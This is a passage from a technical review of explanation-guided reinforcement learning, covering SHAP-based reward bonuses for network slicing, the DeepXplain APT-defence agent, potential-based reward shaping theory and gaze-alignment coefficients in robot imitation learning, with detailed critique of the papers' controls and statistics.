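The ranking can change if actions affect how long an episode lasts. An action that keeps the episode going for 20 steps yields 7.9 more in bonuses than one that ends it after ten, regardless of how good the decisions in between are. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that, for this reason, adding a constant to every reward changes the underlying problem in episodic tasks. The slicing agent trains in episodes, but neither article reports how long they last or what ends them.

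Another oddity is that the algorithm, as printed, stores each transition in memory with only the ordinary reward. The network learns from what is in memory, so the bonus would never reach it. This is probably a notation error, since according to the text the agent receives the combined reward.

### The slicing results

With the bonus, median latency in the low-latency slice was 1.9 ms, compared with 3.5 ms for the same kind of agent without it. Both are well within the 10 ms limit. In the slice for connected machines, the maximum share of dropped traffic, excluding outliers, was 5.2% with the bonus and 7.9% without. For the broadband slice, Rezazadeh and colleagues show learning curves that they describe as converging faster with the bonus. Each measure covers a different slice, so it isn't clear whether the bonus improved all three measures in any one slice, or whether one slice gained at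 another's expense.

*SliceOps* repeats the comparison with the same simulator, network size and learning rate. Median latency was 1.5 ms with the bonus and 3.75 ms without it, and maximum dropped traffic was 4.8% with the bonus and 11.7% without it. The agent with the bonus did better again, which is some evidence that the effect is real. However, maximum dropped traffic without the bonus was 3.8 percentage points higher than in the first article, a bigger difference than the 2.7 points between the two agents in that article. Neither article reports how many training runs its figures come from, so readers can't tell how much difference to expect from chance.

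The bonus also raised median processing time from 6 to 16 seconds, which Rezazadeh and colleagues say faster convergence can make up for. They acknowledge that SHAP values, and even the ranking of features, vary with the random sample of background data the explainer uses, though less so with larger samples. This variation makes the bonus noisy as well.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from the explanations. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to starting Q-learning from different initial values. A new network estimates values near zero. If a bonus raises all the true values by 91, the estimates rise towards the new level faster for actions the agent has tried than for those it hasn't. The agent therefore tends to repeat actions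 it has tried. This caution is useful when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, but in a maze that the agent had to explore, a negative constant helped instead.

The published latencies could be misleading because they come from the training period, including exploration. An agent that settled early on adequate allocations would have lower latencies in this comparison even if its final policy were no better.

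Adding a constant to every reward can also do harm. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the network has to learn the same offset separately for every action, and that errors in learning it can hide the differences between actions. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in a simulated hopping task, the four algorithms they tested lost between 21% and 70% of their advantage over a random policy. That shift was about 25 times the reward a good policy received per step, so a smaller one might do less damage.

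Another possibility is that the bonus drifts. If it rises from 0.91 to 2.7 during training and the memory keeps the old values, an action the agent last tried early on looks 1.8 worse than an equally good one it tried recently. This would reinforce the agent's current preferences.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training two control agents. One would receive a constant bonus of the same average size, and the other would receive the bonuses from a previous run, regardless of its own SHAP values. If either improved as much as the original agent, the improvement would not be caused by tying the bonus to the agent's own SHAP values. Neither article includes such a control.

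### Later versions

Explanation-guided training has since become an established category. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists it as one of three approaches to explainability in open radio networks, along with explaining policies after training and building policies that people can read directly.

*Explanation-Guided Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Joint Resource Allocation and Scheduling* (Adeogun, 2026) applies the original formula to small wireless networks inside factories, where agents choose frequency bands and decide which devices may transmit. The bonus is again one over the largest entropy among stored samples, and it is added to the reward without a weighting factor. Training uses a version of PPO with episodes of exactly 200 steps, so a bonus that is the same for every action shouldn't change which actions are best. It should also largely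 cancel out of PPO's advantage estimates, because the value function learns to predict it.

With four devices per network, Adeogun's agents reduced the probability of failure by 45.52% relative to random decisions. The best conventional method, which used an idealised scheduler with perfect knowledge of the network, reduced it by 46.67%. The agents did well, but they were compared only with conventional methods. Without a run that leaves out the bonus, the result provides no evidence about what the bonus contributes.

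*An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an alignment loss instead of a bonus. The agent allocates network capacity to vehicles, and the loss pulls its attention weights towards Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. These values measure how much the expected return changes when the agent can observe a feature, so the target contains information about reward, unlike the entropy of an attribution. The network met 80.13% of low-latency service requirements, up from 78.0%, and 73.21% of broadband requirements, up from 71.44%. The method also did better than an agent with attention but no Shapley target, so the gain doesn't come from the attention layer alone.

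Eldeeb, Chergui and Debbah (2026), one of whom helped design the original bonus, revise it most thoroughly in *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing*. They train three agents to share a server's processing capacity, using a fixed dataset of 10,000 random transitions. Preliminary networks first learn to estimate the value of the agents' joint actions. For each transition, the researchers compute SHAP values with a network that didn't train on it and turn them into the bounded concentration score. They subtract the dataset's average score, multiply the result by μ and add it to the transition's reward. Final training uses these relabelled rewards.

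This solves the credit-assignment problem because each bonus belongs to a particular action in a particular situation. Subtracting the average also removes the constant offset, so a general shift in rewards can't explain the results. The score still depends on units. In the last column of the table, the same proportions give 0.01, 0.67 or 0.97 depending on scale. Eldeeb and colleagues describe the score more carefully than the 2023 articles do, calling it a measure of "attribution concentration", and state that the bonus can change which policy is optimal.

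They also test different weights. With μ = 0, the agents left capacity unused to avoid exceeding the server's limit, and latency was higher. Latency was lowest at μ = 1 and rose again at large values, where the bonus began to outweigh the ordinary reward. At μ = 1, the agents never exceeded the limit in the test episodes. This is much better evidence than the 2023 comparison, but they don't mention repeating the training, and they don't shuffle the bonuses among transitions to test whether it matters which transition gets which bonus.

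The main effect of the bonus was that agents used more of the server. If the value network's attributions happen to be more concentrated for large allocations, the bonus indirectly rewards agents for requesting more capacity. Shuffling would help to test this simple alternative explanation. The ordinary reward already rewards this directly, with a small coefficient of 0.05, and raising that coefficient might achieve the same effect without an explainer.

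Ablations of this kind sometimes show no clear benefit from a bonus. *Feasibility-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for O-CU and O-DU Mapping in 6G O-RAN* (2026) describes agents that assign network functions to servers and receive an efficiency bonus, unrelated to explanations, when they place every request. Across ten test instances, removing the bonus changed the mean cost from 0.619 to 0.598 for one algorithm and from 0.609 to 0.612 for another. Both differences were within the confidence intervals, and the paper concludes that the bonus did not consistently improve efficiency.

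## What happened when one system used both terms?

In March 2026, Phan and Bauschert described DeepXplain, an agent that defends networks against advanced persistent threats, which are stealthy attacks that proceed in stages over a long period. They trained it with both an alignment loss and a confidence reward. They also trained versions with one of the two terms removed, so their experiments give some indication of what each term adds. The baseline is an earlier version without explanations, from *DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026).

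### From system logs to a defensive action

Every 300 seconds, the system converts recent logs into a provenance graph, which records how processes, files and network connections affected one another. In an example from *Learning the APT Kill Chain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026), PowerShell, a Windows command tool, starts a download program. That program saves a file called payload.exe, which then runs. If a network sensor raises an alert about the download, the system adds the alert to the graph and links it to the process responsible.

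A graph neural network condenses each graph into a vector g of 128 numbers. A stage estimator takes the sequence of these vectors and calculates p, the probabilities of normal operation and of six attack stages: reconnaissance, initial compromise, privilege escalation, lateral movement between machines, command and control, and data theft. The estimator is a separate model, which Phan and Bauschert trained on labelled recordings of staged attacks. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 on recordings of this kind.

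The attacker's true position is hidden, so another network combines g, p and the agent's previous action into a belief state b, a vector that summarises what the system has inferred so far. A PPO policy uses b to choose among 29 actions. Their costs range from 0.01 for routine monitoring to 0.90 for restoring a machine from a snapshot, and disconnecting a machine has a cost of 0.80.

The ordinary reward depends on the attacker's progress. Its security part is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage stays the same and 0 if the attack advances. This part has more weight in later stages, and the training code subtracts a tenth of the action's cost, also weighted by stage. During lateral movement, forcing the attacker back instead of letting the attack advance raises the reward by 1.3, while disconnecting a machine lowers it by only 0.104. The code then scales rewards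 to between −1 and 1.

### Building the explanation target

The policy's attribution φ is the normalised gradient of the chosen action's probability with respect to the belief state:

φᵢ = |∂π(a|b)/∂bᵢ| / Σⱼ |∂π(a|b)/∂bⱼ|

The explanation target starts from the graph. GNNExplainer spends 100 optimisation steps learning which nodes and edges support the stage that the estimator considers most likely, and gives each node v an importance w(v). The system uses these scores to form a weighted sum of the node embeddings h(v), adds the stage probabilities, and normalises the result:

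g* = Σᵥ w(v)·h(v)

t = (W_g g* + W_p p) / ‖W_g g* + W_p p‖₁

W_g and W_p are matrices that convert both kinds of evidence into vectors as long as the belief state. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. The alignment loss is then the squared distance between attribution and target:

L_align = Σᵢ (φᵢ − tᵢ)²

Producing these targets takes a lot of computation. DeepStage trained for 2,000 episodes of 50 to 100 steps, so explaining every graph once over the same schedule would take 10 to 20 million mask updates. Phan and Bauschert do not report how long training took.

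One advantage of this target is that it contains information from the labelled attacks used to train the stage estimator, so the policy isn't simply matching an explanation of itself. But GNNExplainer explains the stage the estimator predicts, even when the prediction is wrong. If the estimator mistakes lateral movement for reconnaissance, the target will reflect the evidence for reconnaissance.

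A more basic problem is that the attribution φ measures how sensitive the policy is to each feature, while the target t is a mixture of embedding values and probabilities. A feature with a large value can have no effect on the policy, and the decision can depend on a feature with a small value. The features of a belief state also have no preset meanings. A recurrent network learns them during training, so there is no reason to expect feature 17, for example, to represent evidence about a suspicious process.

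The target's usefulness therefore depends on the matrices W_g and W_p, and Phan and Bauschert do not explain how they set them. If the matrices are random and fixed, the target may assign importance to arbitrary features and act much like the uninformative sham targets that researchers use as controls. If gradient descent trains the matrices along with the policy, it can reduce the loss by moving the target towards whatever the policy already does.

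DeepStage's description of the policy's input also varies. A table of settings lists the graph vector and the stage probabilities, but not the belief state. If the table is correct, seven of the input features would have clear meanings, and an analyst could tell whether the probability of lateral movement had influenced a decision.

Another problem is that the target can have negative entries, because dividing by a sum of absolute values leaves signs unchanged, while attribution scores are absolute values and can't be negative. For example, projected evidence of (3, −1, 1) gives the target (0.6, −0.2, 0.2). The closest possible attribution is (0.7, 0, 0.3), which leaves a loss of 0.06 that training can't remove. Taking absolute values or applying a softmax to the target would solve the problem, but the published formula includes neither.

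### What the confidence score can measure

The confidence reward combines three scores:

Conf = 0.4·C_graph + 0.2·C_temp + 0.4·C_policy

C_graph is the completeness of the graph explanation, and C_policy is consistency, the cosine between φ and t. C_temp is the bounded concentration score computed over time steps instead of features. Each past graph vector's share measures how strongly it affects the predicted stage.

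Completeness has 40% of the weight, but the 90% rule for graph nodes keeps its value between 0.9 and 1. Phan and Bauschert set the confidence coefficient λ2 to 0.05, so completeness adds between 0.018 and 0.020 to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. Like a constant bonus in network slicing, this can hardly change which action is best unless actions affect the length of an episode.

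Temporal concentration describes the stage estimator. If policy training leaves the estimator unchanged, the agent can affect this score only through events on the network, for example by causing an abrupt event that dominates the estimator's history. Only C_policy depends directly on how the policy uses its inputs.

The consistency score largely duplicates the alignment loss. In the earlier three-feature example, an attribution of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a target of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) had a squared distance of 0.38 and a cosine of 0.60. Moving the attribution halfway to the target lowers the squared distance to 0.095 and raises the cosine to 0.87, which improves both terms. With an alignment coefficient of λ1 = 0.1, as in DeepXplain, the alignment loss contributes 0.0285 to the improvement in the objective and the consistency score contributes about 0.0055.

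The relative contribution of the two terms depends on the number of features. If each of the three features were split into 40 equal parts, the cosine would stay the same but the squared distance would shrink by a factor of 40. With the same coefficients, the consistency score would then contribute about eight times as much as the alignment loss. Phan and Bauschert do not give the length of the belief state, so it isn't clear which term has the stronger effect on agreement in their system.

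### Results on a six-machine network

In the test bed, six virtual machines act as company computers and a seventh acts as the attacker. Caldera, an open-source program that imitates real attackers, runs multi-stage attacks from randomised versions of ten scripts while ordinary activity continues in the background. Phan and Bauschert call the test bed realistic, but a company network can have thousands of machines, and its graphs would be far larger and noisier.

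| Measure | DeepStage | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| Success rate | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Compactness (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.31 |

An episode counts as a success if the agent keeps the attacker from reaching critical stages such as command and control or data theft. The failure rate fell by about a third, from 15.3% to 10.4%. F1 improved by 0.02 to 0.04 at all six attack stages, with the largest gain at privilege escalation. The agent also reacted slightly earlier. On a responsiveness score that Phan and Bauschert do not define, DeepXplain reached 0.86 at the third time step and DeepStage 0.80, though they later settled at 0.98 and 0.97.

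These figures are promising, but the F1 scores are hard to interpret. For a classifier, a hit is a correct label, but the DeepStage and DeepXplain papers do not define a hit or a false alarm for a defensive action. The average is described as "stage-weighted" but equals the plain mean of the six stage scores. If the scores come from the same episodes as the success rate, those for the last two stages depend heavily on the roughly one in ten attacks that the agent failed to stop in time.

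The cost of DeepXplain's actions is also missing. Phan and colleagues plotted security gains against cost for DeepStage, but there is no such comparison for DeepXplain. An agent can stop more attacks by disconnecting machines more readily, and the ordinary reward penalizes this only slightly. Without the costs, readers can't tell whether DeepXplain chose better actions or just more disruptive ones.

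Phan and Bauschert state that all their results are averages over ten runs, but they give no standard deviations or confidence intervals. Their DeepStage figures are identical to those in the earlier paper for every stage and for the success rate, so they may have reused the published results instead of training the baseline again. Since Phan and colleagues do not mention repeated runs in that paper, the comparison could be between a ten-run average and a single run.

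How much this matters depends on how much the results vary by chance. If F1 had a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs and each agent had ten runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0045, and a gain of 0.028 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The uncertainty in the success rate also depends on the number of test attacks, which neither paper reports. With 100 attacks per agent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 4.9-point gain. With 1,000 attacks per agent, it would be about 1.5 points.

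In an earlier comparison, Phan and colleagues removed the stage weights from DeepStage's reward, and average F1 fell from 0.887 to 0.797 and the success rate from 84.7% to 76.7%. The drop in F1 is more than three times the gain from the two explanation terms. Since ordinary changes to the reward can have such large effects, an added term could help for reasons unrelated to the content of the explanations. Training with shuffled explanation scores or a sham target would test this, but Phan and Bauschert report no such control.

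### How much did each term add?

Phan and Bauschert's ablation study removes one term at a time, so it covers the full system and two reduced versions but not a version with neither term. DeepStage can fill that gap because its confidence score comes from explanations computed after training.

| | F1 without confidence reward | F1 with confidence reward | Confidence score without confidence reward | Confidence score with confidence reward |
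|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without alignment loss | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| With alignment loss | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The alignment loss alone raises F1 by 0.023, and the confidence reward alone raises it by 0.013. Using both raises it by 0.028, less than the 0.036 expected if the gains were independent. The alignment loss alone provides 82% of the combined gain. Adding the confidence reward to it raises F1 by only another 0.005, about one standard error assuming a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs.

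The overlap fits the formulas, since both terms reward agreement between φ and t. It could also arise because F1 can't exceed 1 and each further gain becomes harder. We can allow for this by measuring how much each term reduces the shortfall from 1. The confidence reward alone reduces it by 11.5% and the alignment loss alone by 20.4%. If each made the same proportional reduction when combined, F1 would reach 0.920. The reported 0.915 is still lower, but the difference of 0.005 is too small to interpret without knowing the variation between runs.

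The confidence scores show the opposite pattern. The alignment loss alone adds 0.03 and the confidence reward alone adds 0.08, but together they add 0.15. This is surprising if both mainly increase consistency, because the second term should have less left to improve. The alignment loss trains directly for agreement, yet on its own it barely raises a score in which agreement has a weight of 0.4. If the whole increase of 0.03 came from consistency, the average cosine would have risen by only 0.075.

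Separate results for the three parts would help to explain this, but Phan and Bauschert report only the combined score. Completeness varies by no more than 0.1 and has a weight of 0.4, so it can account for at most 0.04 of the total increase of 0.15. Temporal concentration and consistency must account for the other 0.11 or more. If consistency alone accounts for that, the average cosine rose by at least 0.275.

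Calculating consistency requires the matrices W_g and W_p, even for explanations computed after training. If DeepXplain learned these matrices through the alignment loss, the DeepStage baseline had no equivalent training, and its lower score of 0.71 could partly reflect a projection not fitted to its belief states.

Phan and Bauschert conclude that the alignment loss mainly improves decisions and the confidence reward mainly improves explanations. The F1 scores give some support to the first conclusion. For the second, they cite the drop in confidence from 0.86 to 0.74 when they remove the confidence reward. But the reward trains the agent to raise this score, so the drop shows only that the optimisation worked. Phan and Bauschert do not report fidelity or compactness results for the reduced versions, which would be better evidence.

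### Do the explanations identify causes?

Fidelity is a more independent check, because neither training term includes it. To measure it, Phan and Bauschert remove the parts of the input that an explanation identifies and record how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls. Removing more of a graph usually causes a larger fall, so larger explanations can often have higher fidelity just because of their size. DeepXplain's explanations had higher fidelity than those for DeepStage even though they were smaller, with a compactness of 0.31 instead of 0.46, and this is the paper's best evidence that the explanations improved.

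It is less clear why the explanations improved. GNNExplainer explains the stage estimator's prediction, and DeepXplain reuses the estimator's design from DeepStage. If policy training leaves the estimator unchanged, both agents should receive the same explanation for the same graph. Any difference in the averages would then come from the agents encountering different graphs. If an agent contains an attack sooner, the attack may leave a shorter, simpler trail that is easier to explain with a few nodes.

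Training may instead have updated the graph network along with the policy, in which case the estimator's internal features could really have changed. Phan and Bauschert do not say which happened. They could find out by computing both systems' explanations on the same saved set of graphs.

The fidelity measure also needs a fuller definition. It isn't clear whether the prediction is the attack stage or the policy's action, or whether the score is an absolute or a relative fall in confidence. If it is an absolute fall, a model that starts at 0.98 has more room to fall than one that starts at 0.80. A model's score could therefore rise because it became more confident, even if it doesn't depend more on the right evidence.

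Phan and Bauschert go further and attribute the gains to "causally relevant system behaviors rather than spurious correlations". Testing this claim would require an intervention that breaks a correlation while leaving the attack unchanged. In this test bed, every attack comes from the same machine. An agent could learn to treat that machine's network address as a sign of an attack, and this shortcut would work in every randomised version of the scripts. Moving the attacker to a new address would reveal the shortcut, as would giving the old address to a harmless machine and checking whether the agent blocked it.

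Neither paper describes such a test, or an evaluation on attack scripts kept out of training. Measuring fidelity by removing nodes doesn't answer the question either. If a policy has learned the wrong thing, such as relying on the attacker's address, deleting the address will lower its confidence and the explanation will correctly receive a high fidelity score.

### From explanations to incident reports

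Four months later, *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) added a language model that turns DeepXplain's output into incident reports for human analysts. The system converts the stage probabilities, selected graph nodes, important times and reasons for the action into text, and instructs the model to use only this evidence. It then splits the report into claims and checks each against the evidence. If the evidence supports less than 80% of the claims, the system generates the report again.

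In one worked example, an attacker steals passwords from a workstation and uses them to reach a database server. The estimator assigns a probability of 0.78 to lateral movement, and the policy disconnects the workstation's network interface. The explanation traces the attack from a Python script to the password file and then to the remote connection. This explanation is much more useful than a vector of gradients to an analyst deciding whether to reconnect the machine.

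Across the experiments, 92% of the claims in DeepFaith's reports were supported, compared with 68% when the same language model received the explanations without the added structure and instructions. The share of reported events whose timestamps matched the evidence rose from 60% to 88%. However, a threshold of 80% allows reports in which one claim in five is unsupported. In an analysis of 200 reports, 7.5% of DeepFaith's outputs gave an incorrect reason for the action.

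These checks compare reports only with the explanations, so they don't test whether the explanations match the policy. If DeepXplain highlights the wrong process, a report that matches the explanation will repeat the mistake. The reasons for actions are especially uncertain, because DeepXplain expresses them as sensitivities to unnamed features of the belief state. Phan and colleagues list a "textual rationale" among the language model's inputs but do not explain how they derive it from those sensitivities.

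DeepFaith takes DeepXplain's explanations as given, and its experiments do not vary the alignment loss or the confidence reward, so the evidence for combining the two terms in network defence still comes from one set of experiments by the system's designers. As of August 2026, Phan listed DeepStage as presented at a conference on cyber security and DeepXplain as submitted to a workshop.

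## What do the coefficients do?

The coefficients λ1 and λ2 set the weight of the explanation terms relative to task reward, so their values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each. If a programmer multiplies every task reward by ten, λ2 must also rise tenfold to have the same effect.

Published coefficients vary widely as a result. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained with an attention term weighted at 0.5. Adding that term raised the average benchmark score from 57.1 to 61.8. In GazeAct, the robot study with recorded human gaze, the best weight for an attention loss was 0.001. The other losses in the two systems also differ in size, so a weight 500 times larger doesn't necessarily put 500 times as much pressure on attention.

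The exchange rate λ2 can change which action the agent should choose. Suppose action A has a reward of 1.0 and a confidence score of 0.4, while action B has a reward of 0.9 and a confidence score of 0.9. B has 0.1 less reward and 0.5 more confidence, so the two are equally good when λ2 = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The agent should choose A below that value and B above it. Phan and Bauschert report a search range of 0.01 to 0.3 for DeepXplain, which includes this threshold. At 0.05, the value they chose, A totals 1.02 and B totals 0.945. At 0.3, A totals 1.12 and B totals 1.17.

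### Small bonuses over many steps

With λ2 at 0.05 and DeepXplain's average confidence score of 0.86, the bonus is 0.043 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus that continues indefinitely adds 0.043/(1 − 0.99), or 4.3, to the return. The same bonus adds 1.7 over a 50-step episode and 2.7 over a 100-step episode.

The importance of a 4.3 bonus depends on the task. If the ordinary reward can reach 1 at every step, the bonus is small compared with a possible return of 100. Most of the bonus can't influence the agent's choices, because a policy with a confidence score of 0.71 would still collect 3.55. The better explanations therefore add only 0.75 to the return.

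The same bonus can outweigh the task reward when the agent is rewarded only for finishing. Suppose finishing gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that finishes on the 20th step gets a discounted reward of 0.83 and bonuses of 0.78, for a total of 1.6. An agent that never finishes and keeps its confidence score at 0.86 for 100 steps gets 2.7, so the best policy is to avoid finishing.

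### The shaping theorem

Reward designers met this problem long before anyone paid agents for explanations. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus never changes which policies are optimal:

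F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state. At every step the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path of T steps, each potential between the first and the last therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted bonuses add up to

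Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the term with γᵀ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove that term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

Suppose the potential is a confidence score and γ is 0.9. One route passes through states with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 before the episode ends. Its bonuses are 0.31, −0.36 and −0.60. Another route starts in the same state but continues through states with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and its bonuses are −0.41, 0.08 and −0.20. After discounting, the bonuses on each route total −0.5. If the first route's terminal state had a potential of 0.8 instead of zero, that route would gain an extra 0.58 and the guarantee would fail.

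The bonus lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action available in s, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus on transitions that lacks this form, there is an environment where it changes the optimal policy. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but its designer needs to know something about the task to show that it is.

A confidence score makes an awkward potential, because the score of a given state changes as the network learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that change over time:

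F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The sum still cancels as long as the code records each state's potential when the agent arrives and uses that same number when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy before the potential has settled, contrary to what some researchers had thought. They also tested agents with random potentials that never stabilised.

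Two conditions are easy to break with explanation scores. An agent that learns from stored transitions might rescore the state it entered with the current network but keep the old score for the state it left. Bahrpeyma points out that the terms then no longer cancel. Recomputing both scores with the same network makes the terms cancel again at that moment, but the shaped reward still changes as the network changes.

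The other condition concerns what the potential depends on. Bahrpeyma warns that if it depends on the policy's parameters, the proof applies only to an enlarged process whose state includes those parameters, and invariance in the original task doesn't follow. A score computed from the policy's gradients depends on those parameters.

### When the better explanation costs reward

Suppose the designers prefer action B over A because an analyst can check it more easily, and they accept the lower reward. A potential-based bonus won't help, because it leaves A optimal however large the potential is. Any other form of bonus could make B optimal, but this would lower task reward, in some environments perhaps in ways the designers never intended.

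Making the potential depend on actions doesn't help. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that such a potential shifts each action's value by a different amount, so to keep its policy optimal, the agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action. This removes the preference for B. More recent corrections have the same effect. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduced a method that uses the agent's value estimates to adjust an arbitrary bonus so that actions that are worse for the task stay worse overall. Applied to a confidence reward, it would cancel the trade the designers wanted to make.

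They can at least limit the price. Let π be the policy with the highest return J, let π′ be the best policy under the combined objective, and let C be the discounted sum of confidence scores. Since π′ does at least as well as π on J + λ2·C,

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ λ2·(C(π′) − C(π)) ≤ λ2/(1 − γ)

if scores lie between 0 and 1. At λ2 = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss of return is at most 5. The bound assumes that training actually finds the best policy for the combined objective. A noisy bonus could do more damage by preventing that.

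Policies with equal returns are a more promising case, because choosing the one with better explanations doesn't reduce the return. A potential-based bonus shifts their returns equally, so it doesn't favor either one, but it can affect which one the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential produces the same updates as starting Q-learning from different initial values. Those values influence what an agent tries early on. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns, but not how policies rank by return.

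An ordinary bonus with a small coefficient breaks ties. In the choice between A and B, any λ2 below 0.1 leaves A ahead whatever the confidence scores are, because A's reward is 0.1 higher and the scores can't differ by more than 1. But in a real task, designers seldom know the gap between the best policy and the next best. With a neural network, there may be no gap at all, because the parameters can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

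The theorem is about rewards, so it doesn't cover an alignment loss, which changes the network's parameters directly. In the two-feature example, where the change doesn't lower training reward, any positive λ1 will eventually move the weights from (1, 3) to (3.2, 0.8), and a larger λ1 only speeds this up. In real networks, matching the target usually interferes with the task somewhere, and then the size of λ1 matters a great deal.

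### GazeAct

Pani and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with robots that learn by imitation. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, operating the robot through a screen while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. The operators saw one camera view at a time, but the policy uses several, so the researchers transferred each gaze point to the other views using calibrated geometry and image matching. On 300 frames checked by an annotator, the transferred points were on average 1.36 image patches from the correct place. When the transfer failed, the system used a central map. In five sample tasks, this happened for 29% of right-wrist and 21% of left-wrist targets.

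The training objective is the error in copying the demonstrated movements plus λ times the KL divergence between the gaze map and the policy's attention. λ therefore sets how much gaze agreement counts relative to copying error. Because the objective doesn't include task success, increasing λ can raise or lower the success rate.

Pani and colleagues varied the coefficient and the target for six tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The three columns headed by a value of λ use real gaze.

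| Task | No loss | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 10 | Predicted gaze | Central map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate | 39 | 64 | 42 | 24 | 58 | 43 | 36 |
| Cup in container | 66 | 73 | 63 | 30 | 69 | 59 | 57 |
| Towel in basket | 78 | 90 | 72 | 40 | 80 | 73 | 62 |
| Cube on plate | 73 | 82 | 77 | 56 | 77 | 63 | 57 |
| Syringe on tray | 46 | 61 | 41 | 33 | 56 | 44 | 38 |
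| Open rice cooker | 55 | 71 | 53 | 45 | 63 | 51 | 47 |
| Average | 59.5 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 38.0 | 67.2 | 55.5 | 49.5 |

A coefficient of λ = 0.001 raised average success by 14 points, but λ = 0.01 removed the whole gain. If every setting had 100 trials per task, the standard error of a difference between two averages is a little under 3 points. The gain is therefore far larger than chance variation between trials would produce, and the policy at λ = 0.01 can't be distinguished from one trained without the loss. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, for which Pani and colleagues give no figures.

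Pani and colleagues tested no values between 0.01 and 10, and the smallest value they tried worked best, so the optimum could be lower. They conclude that gaze works best as a soft prior. The results fit that conclusion, but the sweep doesn't show how weak the prior should be.

The choice of target mattered as much as the coefficient. Predicted gaze, from an off-the-shelf model, did better than training without an alignment loss on all six tasks and accounted for 7.7 of the 14 points gained. Real gaze added a further 4 to 10 points on each task. The sham targets, central and uniform maps, both lowered average success, so the gain doesn't come from regularising attention in general. The real-gaze results in this comparison use λ = 0.001. If the other targets used the same weight, they might have done better with a different one, although the best weight for a uniform map may well be zero.

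### Were the coefficients chosen on the test trials?

The success rates for λ = 0.001 in the sweep are identical to those in GazeAct's main results, and Pani and colleagues mention no separate trials for tuning, so they may have chosen the coefficient on the trials they report. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how good it is. If three settings were equally good, the highest measured success rate would be about 1.5 points too high on average, given the number of trials here. That is much smaller than the 15-point lead over the next-best coefficient, but the bias would be larger if separate training runs varied a lot.

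The sweep didn't include GazeAct's other twelve tasks, so they give a cleaner estimate. On these, success rose from 42.3% to 51.1%. This gain of 8.8 points is more than four standard errors, but smaller than the 14 points on the six tasks in the sweep. Selection could explain part of the difference, and so could the tasks themselves. Across all 18 tasks, success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

Separate tuning trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the coefficient matters. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the label. They tested each classifier on images where the shortcut still worked and on images where it was random. Several gains on the random images came with losses on the images where the shortcut worked. A designer who tuned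 λ on data like the training data, where the shortcut still helps, would therefore tend to choose a weight close to zero.

Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the random images and reported accuracy on the same images, which biases their reported gains upward. Even so, the terms that constrain attributions raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with only the relevant object visible raised it by up to 4.8 points.

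They also combined four terms, giving each the coefficient that had worked best for it alone. The combination didn't reliably keep the gains of the best single term, and it often lost more accuracy where the shortcut still worked. In a system with both an alignment loss and a confidence reward, values of λ1 and λ2 that work well separately may therefore work poorly together.

### Weights that fall during training

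A coefficient can also start positive and be reduced to zero, rather than stay fixed. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* introduced this approach for arbitrary bonuses. The aim is for the optimal policy at the end of training to be the same as it would be without the bonus.

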